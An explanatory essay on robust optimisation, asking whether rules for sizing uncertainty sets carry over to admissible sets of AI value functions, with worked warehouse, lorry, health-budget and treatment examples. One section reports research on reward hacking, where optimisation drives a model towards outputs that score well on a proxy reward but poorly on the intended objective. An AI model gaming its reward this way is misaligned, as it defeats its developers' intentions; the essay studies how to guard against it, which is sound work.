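# Do the rules for sizing uncertainty sets in operations research carry over to sets of AI value functions?

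## Two kinds of not knowing: uncertain parameters and admissible value functions

Operations research is the mathematical study of decisions such as how much stock to hold or how to spread an investment. One branch of it, robust optimisation, deals with decisions that depend on numbers nobody knows exactly. The planner defines a set of values that such a number might take, called the uncertainty set, and looks for a decision that works acceptably whichever of those values turns out to be right. A larger set gives more protection but usually raises costs or lowers returns, so researchers have studied at length how large the set should be.

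Some AI researchers now use the same mathematics for a different unknown. A system that acts on people's behalf needs a rule for scoring outcomes, and its designers may not know which rule to give it. They can collect the candidates in a set and ask for behaviour that scores tolerably under each one. Although the two problems share formulas, the advice about how large to make the set may not carry over. Next year's demand for a product will be some number, but philosophers dispute whether the weight one good deserves against another is a number in that sense. People may also revise the weights they hold, perhaps because of something the system did.

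### A decision with an unknown number in it

The older way to handle an unknown number is to give it a probability distribution, then optimise the average result or optimise under a cap on the chance of failure. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, describe an alternative in which the planner specifies only a set of possible values, without probabilities. Their reasons are that in many applications a set fairly describes what the planner knows, and that the resulting problems are often much easier to solve.

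The decision is x, the unknown number is u, the uncertainty set is U and the payoff is f(x, u). The worst case of x is the lowest f(x, u) over all u in U. The maximin rule picks the x with the highest worst case.

Their opening example is an investor who divides money between ten risky assets and cash, and who wants a high expected return with little chance of a loss. The exact version of the problem caps the probability of a loss. The robust version demands that the portfolio lose nothing for any combination of returns in a set R. Bertsimas and colleagues tried three shapes for R, each with a dial for its size:

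- an ellipsoid around the average returns, where the dial is the radius;
- a set in which each return may fall from its average towards a floor, but the falls, summed across assets, may not exceed a number Γ, the budget of uncertainty (at Γ = 0 only the averages are in the set, and at Γ = 10 every asset may do its worst at once);
- a set of averages over groups of past months, which grows as the groups shrink.

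A bigger R generally lowers both the expected return and the chance of a loss. On 300 months of market data, the exact method did slightly better than the ellipsoid and the monthly averages when the future matched the record, cutting the probability of a loss by at most two or three percentage points. Portfolios from the Γ set tended to be too cautious. When the researchers perturbed every return by up to 2%, at least one robust method beat the exact one every time, and the Γ portfolios barely changed. This was a single random trial, though the researchers call the result typical. Solving 600 robust problems took just under ten minutes, while solving eight exact ones took more than five hours.

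The investor still has to choose the size of the uncertainty set. According to *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021), researchers often take the set as given rather than explain how to construct it. A sizing rule is any procedure for choosing the set's size. The best-known rules convert a tolerated probability of failure into a radius or a value of Γ.

### Four options and one weight

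A smaller example shows the effect of size. A firm supplies two products from one warehouse and has four plans for running it. Each plan has one score for how well it serves an order for the first product and another for the second. Plan A scores (10, 0), plan B scores (0, 8), the mixed plan M scores (6, 5), and the status quo S scores (3, 3). If w is the share of next year's orders that are for the first product, a plan's average service per order is w times its first score plus (1 − w) times its second. Regret, in the last column, is the gap between a plan's average and the best average that any plan reaches at the same w.

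| Plan | Total at w | Worst case, w in [0.6, 0.7] | Worst case, w in [0.5, 0.7] | Largest regret, w in [0.5, 0.7] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10w | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 8 − 8w | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| M | 5 + w | 5.6 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| S | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

If the firm is confident that w lies between 0.6 and 0.7, maximin picks A, whose worst case is 6, compared with 5.6 for M. If the firm lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.5, maximin picks M, whose worst case is 5.5, compared with 5 for A. The two worst cases are equal when 10w = 5 + w, which gives w = 5/9, or about 0.56, so setting the lower limit at 0.55 instead of 0.6 changes the choice from A to M.

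Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret over the set is smallest. On the wider interval, it still picks A. At w = 0.5, plan A yields 5 and the best option, M, yields 5.5, so A's regret is 0.5. At w = 0.7, plan M yields 5.7 and A yields 7, so M's regret is 1.3. Minimax regret also depends on the interval's size, but it takes a wider interval to change its choice. With the top fixed at 0.7, it switches to M once the bottom drops below about 0.41. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, both rules would pick M.

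The firm can work out in advance how much it gives up for protection. Suppose its best guess, the nominal value, is w = 0.65. At that value A yields 6.5 and M yields 5.65, so a firm that chose M for safety gives up 0.85, about 13%, if the guess is right. The operations researchers Bertsimas and Sim named this loss the price of robustness. *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* reverses the usual order by fixing the acceptable loss first and then looking for the most robust decision within that limit. A firm willing to give up at most 10% of its nominal result has to stay with A, but with a limit of 15% it can choose M.

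### Value functions, and why a designer might keep several

A value function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, the term has a narrower meaning. It refers to the total reward the system can expect from a given situation onwards. The rule that assigns the rewards is called the reward function, and it is the counterpart of a value function in the ordinary sense. People also confuse a situation's reward with this expected total in practice. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) points out that someone asked to say how good a situation is may instead say how good the situations it leads to are.

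Regan and Boutilier list two further obstacles. People find it very hard to turn their preferences into exact numbers, and a full reward function needs a number for every action in every situation. Engineers also can't observe a reward function at work the way they can observe how a machine responds to its controls. Regan and Boutilier therefore replace the single function with a "feasible reward set" of every reward function that fits what the designer knows so far, whether from prior bounds, a user's answers or observed behaviour. They then look for the policy (the system's rule for what to do in each situation) with the smallest maximum regret over that set. If that maximum is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever function in the set is right. They prefer regret to maximin because under maximin the bleakest reward function determines the choice, even if no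 policy could have done well under it.

Incomplete knowledge matters because a rough reward function often gives roughly good behaviour, but only up to a point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, separates the objective that developers want, which nobody observes, from the proxy reward used in training, which comes from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts a system towards outputs that score higher on the proxy and lower on the intended objective.

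*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a three-answer example. A language model gives one of three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the third answer, and so scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the model's ordinary output, the proxy's correlation with true quality is about 0.88, because its one serious error is on an answer the model rarely gives. But a system that maximises the proxy always gives that answer, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

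Experiments on language models show a milder version. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that intended reward at first rises as optimisation moves a model away from its starting behaviour, and later stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and much smaller models learned proxies from between 600 and 300,000 of its pairwise comparisons. The researchers then selected the answer that the proxy scored highest from pools of up to 8,192 answers. The best gain in intended reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Five hundred times the data raises that term by only about 40%, so more comparisons make a proxy safer to optimise, but only slowly. The researchers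 specified the intended reward in this experiment themselves, which designers cannot do with real people.

A wrong proxy does not always do damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It is wrong everywhere but still ranks every output correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors fall on the behaviour that optimisation favours. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) grant that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign and that designers can typically repair the objective, but they worry about much more capable systems. They prove that, under certain conditions, a system able to maximise a fixed proxy for outcomes does worse than one that knows nothing about its surroundings, while the right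 limit on its capability would have produced good results. The theorem does not establish how far real systems meet those conditions.

One response is to avoid relying on any single function. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, a known way of behaving used as a baseline. They take every reward function whose correlation with the proxy, on that policy's behaviour, equals a chosen level r, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Lowering r gives more protection but keeps the system less close to the proxy. The guarantee holds if the intended reward lies in the set, so it depends on the choice of r, just as the investor's guarantee depends on the choice of Γ.

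Liu and colleagues, like Regan and Boutilier, address ignorance of a reward that somebody intends but the designer has not fully determined. An admissible set is broader and contains the value functions that a system is not entitled to rule out. A function can belong to it because the evidence has not excluded it, or because some of the people affected hold it and nobody has the standing to overrule them.

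### The same arithmetic with a moral weight

Suppose now that the four options are ways to spend a health budget. The first score measures years of life gained, the second measures relief from chronic pain, and w is the moral weight of the first relative to the second. Citizens disagree about w. Each w between 0.5 and 0.7 gives one value function, and together these functions form an admissible set. The figures in the table don't change. Maximin still picks A on the narrow interval and M on the wide one, and choosing M still loses 0.85 at w = 0.65.

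The claim that the set is large enough means different things in the two cases. For the warehouse, it means that next year's share will fall inside the interval, or would do so in, say, nineteen years out of twenty, and the firm can check this after some years. For the health budget, it might mean that the interval contains the correct weight, if there is one. It might mean that the interval contains each citizen's preferred weight, or most citizens', in which case trimming its edges leaves people out. Or it might mean only that a committee agreed to the interval. The price of robustness also becomes unclear, because it depends on a nominal value, and a health ministry's 0.65 may be one party's opinion rather than an estimate like the firm's.

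Policy analysts have long put the two problems side by side. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term "deep uncertainty" to cases where experts or stakeholders "do not know or cannot agree on" the right models, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. That definition covers the warehouse and the health budget alike, which is no proof that the same remedy suits both. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give reasons for doubt: a reward function may fail to capture even one person's values, because people construct preferences out of reasons, hold some values that they do not trade off against each other, and want different things at different times and in different contexts. A moral weight may differ from a share of demand in any of these respects:

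- Next year's share of demand will have a true value, and a moral weight may have none.
- Order books are direct data on demand, whereas choices and survey answers bear on a moral weight only through assumptions about how people express their values, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the same behaviour can fit more than one set of assumptions.
- A firm can count how often past shares fell outside a given range, but there may be no series of cases in which a moral weight falls inside or outside one.
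- Average service per order is a common unit at every w, while two people's value functions may share no unit, so that rescaling one of them could change which counts as the worst case.
- Demand has no interest in defeating the firm's plan, whereas people with a stake may gain by overstating their weights, and an optimiser searches out whatever errors the set has left in.
- Demand may drift at a pace that past records show, and moral weights may shift for reasons that no record foreshadows.
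- The firm's plan may leave the pattern of orders much as it was, while an AI system that advises or serves people may alter the very weights by which they judge it.

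## Theorems that size a parameter set, and what each one assumes

The warehouse firm had one unknown number, so it could get more protection only by widening the interval and accepting a higher cost. The best-known sizing rules apply to decisions that depend on many unknown numbers. If the errors in those numbers are independent, some will cancel out, and the planner can keep a far smaller margin than the sum of the worst cases.

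A lorry with a weight limit carries 100 crates, each listed at 20 kg, though each weight may be off by up to 2 kg in either direction. The listed total is 2,000 kg, but the true total could be from 1,800 to 2,200 kg. The planner has to decide how much spare capacity to leave.

Let d_j be the largest possible error for crate j (2 kg here), and let z_j be the fraction of it that occurs, a number between −1 and 1. The load exceeds its listed total by the sum of z_j d_j over all crates. A sizing rule specifies which combinations of z_1, …, z_n the planner must guard against, and the margin has to cover the largest excess any of them produces.

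### Full intervals

Allen Soyster published the simplest rule in 1973. In its usual form, it allows every number to take its worst value at the same time, so the margin is the sum of all the d_j, or 200 kg for the lorry. The load never exceeds the limit as long as each true weight lies within its interval. The planner doesn't need probabilities or any assumption about how the errors are related.

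The margin grows in proportion to the number of crates, which is excessive if the errors are unrelated. If each crate were equally likely to be 2 kg over or 2 kg under, independently of the others, all 100 would be over about once in 10³⁰ trips.

### The ellipsoid

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski kept the intervals but also limited the combined errors by requiring the squares of the z_j to sum to at most Ω², where Ω is the radius. Measured in kilograms, this set is an ellipsoid with its ends cut off by the intervals. It requires a margin of at most Ω times the square root of the sum of the d_j².

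*Probabilistic guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) shows that if the z_j are independent, average zero and stay between −1 and 1, the probability of breaking the limit is at most exp(−Ω²/2), however many crates there are. To tolerate a failure probability of ε, the planner sets Ω = √(2 ln(1/ε)). For ε = 1%, Ω is about 3.03 and the lorry's margin is 3.03 × 20, or roughly 61 kg instead of 200 kg. For one in a million, Ω is about 5.26 and the margin is about 105 kg.

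The guarantee can hold even when the true errors lie outside the set. Suppose again that each crate is off by exactly 2 kg, up or down. The squares of the z_j then always sum to 100, but the set for a 1% failure rate allows a sum of only about 9.2. The set therefore has zero coverage, yet the load breaks the limit at most once in a hundred trips because the errors nearly cancel in the total. A designer who wants an admissible set of value functions to include every citizen's view needs a guarantee of membership, which this theorem does not provide.

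A planner who assumes more about the errors can use a smaller set. Bertsimas and colleagues list several such assumptions. If each error is symmetric about zero and small errors are more likely than large ones, an Ω of only 1.75 is enough for the same 1%, and the margin falls to 35 kg even though the intervals on the crates are unchanged.

### The budget Γ, derived step by step

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim capped the sum of the absolute values of the z_j at Γ, the budget of uncertainty. In the worst case, the Γ crates with the largest d_j hit their limits and the others match their labels, so the margin is the sum of those Γ largest d_j. (If Γ is not a whole number, the margin also includes the remaining fraction of the next largest d_j.) A linear planning problem stays linear with this set, whereas the ellipsoid adds a square root. Keeping the problem linear helps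 a great deal when the decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to load a crate.

Their simple bound on the probability of failure is exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. The derivation starts with a load that satisfies the protected constraint for a whole number Γ. We call the Γ crates with the largest d_j the covered crates.

1. The load leaves a margin at least as large as the sum of the covered crates' d_j. It breaks the limit only if the actual excess, the sum of z_j d_j over all crates, is larger than that.
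2. Subtract the covered crates' actual errors from both sides. The limit breaks only if the uncovered crates' z_j d_j sum to more than the covered crates' (1 − z_j) d_j. No z_j exceeds 1, so no term on the right is negative.
3. Let r be the smallest d_j among the covered crates. Putting r in place of every covered d_j can only shrink the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds whenever the limit breaks. Dividing by r and rearranging gives Σ g_j z_j > Γ, where g_j is 1 for a covered crate and d_j/r, which is at most 1, for an uncovered one. (If r is zero, the uncovered crates cannot err at all and the limit holds.)
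4. For any positive number θ, Markov's inequality gives P(Σ g_j z_j > Γ) ≤ exp(−θΓ) × E[exp(θ Σ g_j z_j)], where E denotes an average over the errors.
5. Independence enters here. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the last factor splits into n separate factors E[exp(θ g_j z_j)].
6. Symmetry enters here. If z_j and −z_j are equally likely, each factor equals E[cosh(θ g_j z_j)], which is at most cosh(θ), which in turn is at most exp(θ²/2).
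7. Multiplying everything together gives exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ). This is smallest at θ = Γ/n, where it equals exp(−Γ²/2n).

Steps 1 to 4 hold for any errors that stay within their intervals, however strongly the errors depend on one another. Step 6 would also hold, with a slightly longer argument, if the errors merely averaged zero, but the assumption behind step 5 can't be weakened in this way.

Bertsimas and colleagues derive both this bound and the ellipsoid's from a single quantity, ρ, which they call robust complexity. It is the distance a set extends from its centre in the direction where it extends least, and the probability of failure is at most exp(−ρ²/2). For a ball of radius Ω, ρ is Ω. For the budget set, ρ is at least Γ/√n if the errors stay within their intervals, so the bound is again exp(−Γ²/2n).

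### How large Γ has to be

Bertsimas and Sim also proved a tighter bound. In place of the exponential it uses the chance that n fair coins, scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, add up to about Γ or more. For 100 coins and a Γ of 24.3, that is the chance of getting about 62 or 63 heads. Their table gives the Γ needed to keep the probability of failure below 1%:

| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Γ from the simple bound | Γ from the tighter bound | Tighter Γ as a share of n |
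|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

For large n, the tighter Γ is close to 1 + 2.33√n, so it grows much more slowly than the number of coefficients. For the lorry, this Γ gives a margin of 24.3 × 2 kg, or about 49 kg.

With only five coefficients, the planner has to protect against the full interval of each one. If each coefficient is independently equally likely to be at either end of its interval, all five take their worst values one time in 32, or about 3%, so a smaller set can fail more than 1% of the time. A dispute over two or three moral weights belongs in the same row of the table, because even if someone could defend the probabilities, there would be too few weights for their errors to cancel.

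These values of Γ have to work for every load the planner might choose, so they can be far larger than a particular load needs. Bertsimas and colleagues also give a bound to apply after solving the problem, exp(−m²/2D), where m is the margin that the chosen decision leaves and D is the sum of its d_j². Suppose ten crates may be off by 2 kg and the other ninety by only 0.2 kg. With Γ = 10, the margin is 20 kg. The simple bound gives a risk of up to 61%, and the bound for this particular load gives about 1%. A planner can therefore choose a modest Γ and then check whether the decision is safer than the general formula implied.

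Bertsimas and Sim measured how much value this protection sacrifices in a knapsack problem, in which a planner picks the most valuable items that fit within a capacity. They generated 200 items whose weights might be off by up to 10%. Without protection, the best selection was worth 5,592. With Γ at 36.8, which keeps the chance of exceeding the capacity below 0.57%, it was worth 5,506, a loss of 1.54%. Protecting against the full intervals reduced it to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%.

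Those figures come from one artificial knapsack problem, in which even full protection caused a fairly small loss. In the warehouse example, where a single number was uncertain, choosing the safer plan led to a loss of about 13%. Most of the difference between the knapsack losses of 1.54% and 5.5% comes from knowing that the 200 errors are independent.

### One coin behind every error

Suppose the lorry's crates all went over the same faulty scale, and one fair coin toss decides whether every z_j is 1 or every z_j is −1. Independence is the only assumption that fails, since each error is still symmetric, averages zero and stays within its interval.

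Suppose a load uses its whole allowance, so that the listed total plus the protection for Γ crates equals the limit. On heads, the load exceeds its listed total by the sum of all the d_j, but the margin is the sum of only the Γ largest. The load therefore breaks the limit half the time whenever Γ is below n and the uncovered crates have some error. With n = 100 and Γ = 99, the simple bound would put the probability at about 5 × 10⁻²², but the true probability is 50%.

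Γ still affects the size of the overload. The lorry is 2 kg over its limit at Γ = 99 and about 151 kg over at Γ = 24.3. A larger Γ therefore helps a planner who cares about the size of an overload as well as its frequency, but this benefit is not the one the theorem establishes.

The ellipsoid does no better. On heads the lorry's excess is 200 kg, and the margin for a 1% failure rate was 61 kg.

Weaker links between errors also raise the chance of overloading. Suppose the crates come from ten suppliers, ten crates each, and each supplier's scale is off by the full 2 kg, with up and down equally likely. There are then only ten independent errors instead of a hundred. With Γ at 24.3, the load breaks the limit whenever seven or more suppliers err upwards, which has a probability of about 17% rather than the 1% the planner expected.

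Bertsimas and colleagues call independence "an admittedly strong assumption", although many earlier guarantees rest on it. Without it, they can still prove a bound of exp(−ρ²/2n), but this is very weak for errors confined to intervals. A ball that contains every possible combination of errors has a radius of √n, and at that radius the bound is exp(−1/2), or about 61%. A lower bound requires an even larger ball, so the formula justifies excluding any possible combination of errors only if the planner can tolerate a failure rate above 61%.

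For an admissible set, it would matter whether the errors in different moral weights have separate causes. If one group of people supplied all the weights, or one theory shaped them, they may share an error, and adding more weights from the same source would not help. The budget formula would still allow the designer a smaller Γ relative to n with each weight added.

### Setting the radius from past errors

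Conformal calibration uses a record of past forecasting errors to build a set for the next outcome, without a formula for how the errors arise. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) describe the standard version in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*. The planner fits a forecasting model on some of the data and holds the rest back. For each held-out case, a score measures how far the outcome lay from the forecast. To reach a coverage of 1 − α with n held-out cases, the planner sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. That score becomes the radius, and the set for the next case contains every outcome whose score is no larger.

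With 99 past loads and a target of 95%, the radius is the 95th smallest score. With 19 past loads, it is the largest score. With fewer than 19, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so the radius is infinite. A finite radius therefore requires at least 19 past loads for 95% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint probability distribution of the past cases and the next one doesn't change when they are reordered. If that holds, and ignoring ties, the next score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks no higher than the chosen position is therefore that position divided by n + 1, which is at least 1 − α. This proof holds however good the forecasting model is, though a poor model produces a bigger set.

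Conformal calibration still works with the faulty scale. Suppose the score is the amount by which a whole load exceeds its listed total. About half of past loads will show an excess of 200 kg, so the planner will almost certainly set a margin of 200 kg. The errors of crates in the same load can depend on each other in any way, because each load contributes only one score. But the next load must resemble the earlier ones, so the guarantee no longer holds if someone replaces the scale with a worse one tomorrow. If each error is larger than the one before, the next outcome may fall outside the set every time.

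The 95% is also an average over cases, so a set that covers 95% of all loads may cover 99% of the light ones and a much smaller share of the heavy ones.

Tuning the set on the same records used to compute its radius weakens the guarantee. Chen and colleagues let an algorithm choose the set's shape to improve the objective value of the resulting decision. This shape overfits the data, and a radius computed on the same data is too small, so they recompute the radius on fresh cases. *Which Directions Matter?* (Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for planners who want to protect against only a few of many possible directions of error. It adds a safety allowance large enough to cover every selection the planner could have made. With 50 candidate directions, at most three of them selected, 2,000 independent samples and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 5.8 percentage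 points. A planner who wants 90% coverage would then set the radius at the 95.8th percentile of past scores.

The scenario approach uses data without building a set. The planner draws sample values of the unknown numbers and requires the decision to hold for all of them. Bertsimas and colleagues quote a formula for how many samples are enough. For 100 unknown numbers, a failure rate of 1% and 99% confidence, it gives about 107,000. The samples must also come from something close to the true distribution, which a set was meant to replace.

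### Sweeping the size

All these rules require a tolerated probability of failure as an input, and none of them determines whether it should be 1% or 10%. Many analysts therefore solve the problem for a range of set sizes and look at the results before choosing one.

The investor example in the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues used this approach, with 200 sizes for each shape of set. Plotting each portfolio's expected return against its chance of a loss showed the investor how much return they would give up for each reduction in risk. Even when the data were perturbed by 5%, the Γ set's curve hardly moved, while the curves for the other two sets and the exact method were severely distorted.

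Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, prove guarantees for such a curve. At each size they estimate the miscoverage (how often the outcome falls outside the set) and the average regret. Each estimate averages over the past cases plus one more, which is assumed to have the worst possible loss. If 3 of 30 past outcomes fell outside the set, the plain average is 10% and their estimate is (3 + 1)/31, or about 13%. They prove that each estimate is on average at least as high as the true value if the cases are exchangeable and the loss has a known upper limit.

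The bound holds only on average, so one particular record could still be misleading. For independent cases, Zhou and Zhu give an extra allowance that makes the bound hold with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, the allowance for miscoverage is about 34 percentage points with 30 cases and about 5 points with 1,000.

A planner who picks the most attractive point on the curve will tend to pick one that looks better than it is by chance, and the guarantee may then fail. Zhou and Zhu therefore split the data in two. The planner chooses a size using the curve from one half, then reports the miscoverage and regret estimated for that size from the other half. This makes the reported figures valid again but leaves less data for each step.

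They tested the method on four simulated problems: a linear programme, a stocking decision, a portfolio and a shortest route. They compared it with three ordinary methods that aim at 95% coverage, one of them conformal. All three had low miscoverage and high regret, whereas the new method came close to the best trade-off under a preference between the two that the researchers had fixed beforehand. A 95% rule cannot be expected to satisfy a preference it ignores, so the comparison is better evidence about the habit of fixing 95% than about conformal sets. In the stocking and portfolio problems, some set sizes gave both more miscoverage and more regret than others, which a planner would discover only by trying a range of sizes.

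A planner may find it easier to name an acceptable result than a probability. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) start from a target cost and look for the least fragile decision. Fragility is the smallest number k such that the cost never exceeds the target by more than k times the forecasting error. They prove that if uncertainty affects only the objective and some technical conditions hold, choosing a target and choosing a coverage level lead to the same family of decisions, so each target has a matching level of reliability.

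Under the same theory, each unit of extra reliability brings a loss of k divided by the density of past errors at the current radius. Suppose k is 2 and the density is 0.5, meaning that a unit of distance at that density would contain half of all errors. One more percentage point of reliability then brings a loss of 0.01 × 2/0.5, or 0.04. Further out, where the density is only 0.05, the same point brings a loss of 0.4. The loss is larger where the planner has seen few errors because the radius must grow further to include one more.

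### Calibrating regret instead of the number

A forecasting error and its consequences can differ widely in size. Suppose the warehouse firm expects w to be 0.6 and picks plan A. If w turns out to be 0.9, the forecast missed by 0.3, but A is still the best plan, so the firm has lost nothing. If w turns out to be 0.5, the forecast missed by only 0.1, but M would have been better and the regret is 0.5. Using an interval around the forecast means treating the larger miss as more serious.

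Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Residuals*, therefore apply conformal calibration to regret, for decisions that solve a linear programme. They compute the regret of the forecast-based decision in each held-out case, sort the results, and use the value at the same position as before as the threshold. If the cases are exchangeable and the forecasting model was trained on separate data, the regret in the next case stays below that threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The threshold is in units of cost, so a planner can judge it much more easily than a radius.

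The threshold certifies one decision, but using it to search for a better one can fail. The natural set to search over contains all costs under which the original decision has small regret. If some costs make that decision the best one, multiplying them all by a million leaves its regret at zero, so the new costs are also in the set, but every other decision's regret grows a millionfold. Zhao and colleagues prove that, unless something else limits the costs, every alternative has infinite worst-case regret, so the search always returns the original decision. Such rescaling is contrived for costs in pounds, but it is a real possibility for value functions that share no unit.

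The remedy is SPO+, a stricter score from earlier work that is never smaller than the true regret and rises as the costs move away from the scale of the forecast. A set built with this score allows a meaningful comparison between decisions. It also gives a quick test for when the planner can stop. If the chosen decision beats the next-best one under the forecast by at least half the calibrated threshold, its worst regret over the set is zero.

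On a knapsack problem in which the planner may take fractions of items, re-optimising over this set reduced the 95th percentile of regret by 9.1% and the average regret in the worst 5% of cases by 13.1%, compared with trusting the forecast. When the researchers allowed only decisions at the corners of the feasible region, 90% of the original choices did not change. These gains are modest, and they depend on having past cases whose true costs became known.

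### What remains without a probability model

When the unknown has no probabilities, the planner can still use a scoring rule, which here means any formula that scores each decision at each possible value of the unknown. These scores are enough to compute worst cases, regrets and losses at a nominal value, but not a failure rate.

| Sizing rule | What the planner needs besides a scoring rule | What the planner can still compute without it |
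|---|---|---|
| Full intervals | Limits that contain each number | The best worst case for any limits someone proposes |
| Ellipsoid or budget Γ | Independent errors that average zero (symmetric ones for the tighter Γ bound) | A worst case for each Ω or Γ, with no failure rate attached |
| Conformal radius | Exchangeable past cases with known outcomes | The worst case within any chosen distance of a nominal value |
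| Certified trade-off curve | The same, and an upper limit on the loss | A curve of worst case against loss at the nominal value |
| Calibrated regret | The same past cases, and a forecast made from separate data | The regret of each decision at each value in the set |
| Target cost | A measure of distance from the forecast, and past cases to attach a reliability | Whether a decision meets the target everywhere in a given set |

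Full intervals carry over almost unchanged because their guarantee doesn't use probability. The guarantee still depends on the intervals' limits. Without probabilities, someone has to set those limits by judgement or, for an admissible set, perhaps from people's answers to preference questions.

The price-first method from the previous section and a sweep over set sizes also work without probabilities, provided someone can defend the nominal value. Under maximin, lowering the bottom of the interval for the four plans causes no loss down to 5/9 and a loss of 0.85 below that. The exact size of the set therefore matters only in whether its lower end falls above or below 5/9.

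The firm then only has to judge whether shares below 5/9 are a serious possibility, which is a much narrower question than how large the interval should be. Its order books can help with that. But no value of Ω or Γ, and no number of past cases, will settle whether the health ministry may leave out citizens who put the weight at 0.5.

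## Operations research applied to values: sets of utility functions built from people's answers

The health ministry can't compute a worst case until somebody sets the ends of its interval, and the obvious way to set them is to ask people. Operations researchers already do something similar for attitudes to risk. Two investors can agree on the odds of every outcome and still choose differently, because one minds losses more than the other. Economists describe such an attitude with a utility function, a value function that gives each outcome a number so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average number. Hardly anyone can write down their own utility function, so researchers in preference robust optimisation keep every one that fits a person's answers and choose the decision with the best worst case across them.

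### Answers as cuts

*Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects* (Wu, Haskell and colleagues, 2022) traces the approach to *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (Armbruster and Delage, 2015). Suppose every outcome lies between a worst value a and a best value b. The basic method then has four steps.

1. The analyst fixes the scale by setting u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change which gambles it ranks higher, though the choice of scale can affect which function counts as the worst.
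2. The starting set contains every increasing function on that scale. The analyst may also require a shape. A concave function, in which each extra unit adds no more than the one before, describes someone averse to risk.
3. The analyst offers the person two lotteries, W and Y. If the person prefers W, the analyst discards every function whose average over W is lower than its average over Y.
4. For each possible decision, the analyst finds the remaining function that gives it the lowest average utility, then picks the decision for which this lowest average is highest.

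Each answer, a choice between two lotteries, puts a linear inequality on the values of the utility function u at the lotteries' outcomes. Requiring u to be concave adds more linear inequalities. If the list of outcomes is finite, a linear programme can therefore find the worst-case utility function in the set.

Hu and Mehrotra (2015) build the set differently. An increasing utility function u that runs from 0 to 1 has the same form as a cumulative probability distribution, so they read u(t) as the chance that an outcome of t meets a random target. They can then put upper and lower limits on the function and its slope, and add a person's answers as further conditions. The probabilities describe the person's taste, not the chance that a function in the set is the right one.

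### Three answers about a treatment

A patient may gain nought, one, two or three years of life from treatment. The scale fixes u(0) = 0 and u(3) = 1, which leaves two unknown numbers, p = u(1) and q = u(2). Three treatments are available:

- a drug that gives one year for certain, with a score of p;
- radiotherapy, with a 70% chance of two years and otherwise none, with a score of 0.7q;
- an operation, with a 48% chance of three years and otherwise none, with a score of 0.48.

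If the doctor assumes the patient is risk-averse, the possible pairs (p, q) form a triangle with corners at (1/3, 2/3), (1/2, 1) and (1, 1). The doctor then asks three questions.

1. One year for certain, or an even chance of three years or none? The patient takes the certain year, so p is at least 0.5.
2. One year for certain, or a 70% chance of three? She takes the gamble, so p is at most 0.7.
3. Two years for certain, or a 90% chance of three? She takes the gamble, so q is at most 0.9.

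The scores in the table are in the order drug, radiotherapy, operation.

| After | Area left | Worst cases | Maximin picks | Largest regrets | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 100% | 0.333, 0.467, 0.48 | Operation | 0.20, 0.30, 0.52 | Drug |
| Answer 1 | 75% | 0.50, 0.525, 0.48 | Radiotherapy | 0.20, 0.30, 0.52 | Drug |
| Answer 2 | 48% | 0.50, 0.525, 0.48 | Radiotherapy | 0.20, 0.105, 0.22 | Radiotherapy |
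| Answer 3 | 24% | 0.50, 0.525, 0.48 | Radiotherapy | 0.13, 0.105, 0.22 | Radiotherapy |

The first answer changes the maximin choice and the second changes the minimax-regret choice. The third halves the remaining area but changes neither choice, so the area of the set is a poor measure of how much the doctor still needs to learn. On this scale, the worst function for any treatment is the one with the lowest p and q, so an answer that only removes high values can't affect the maximin choice.

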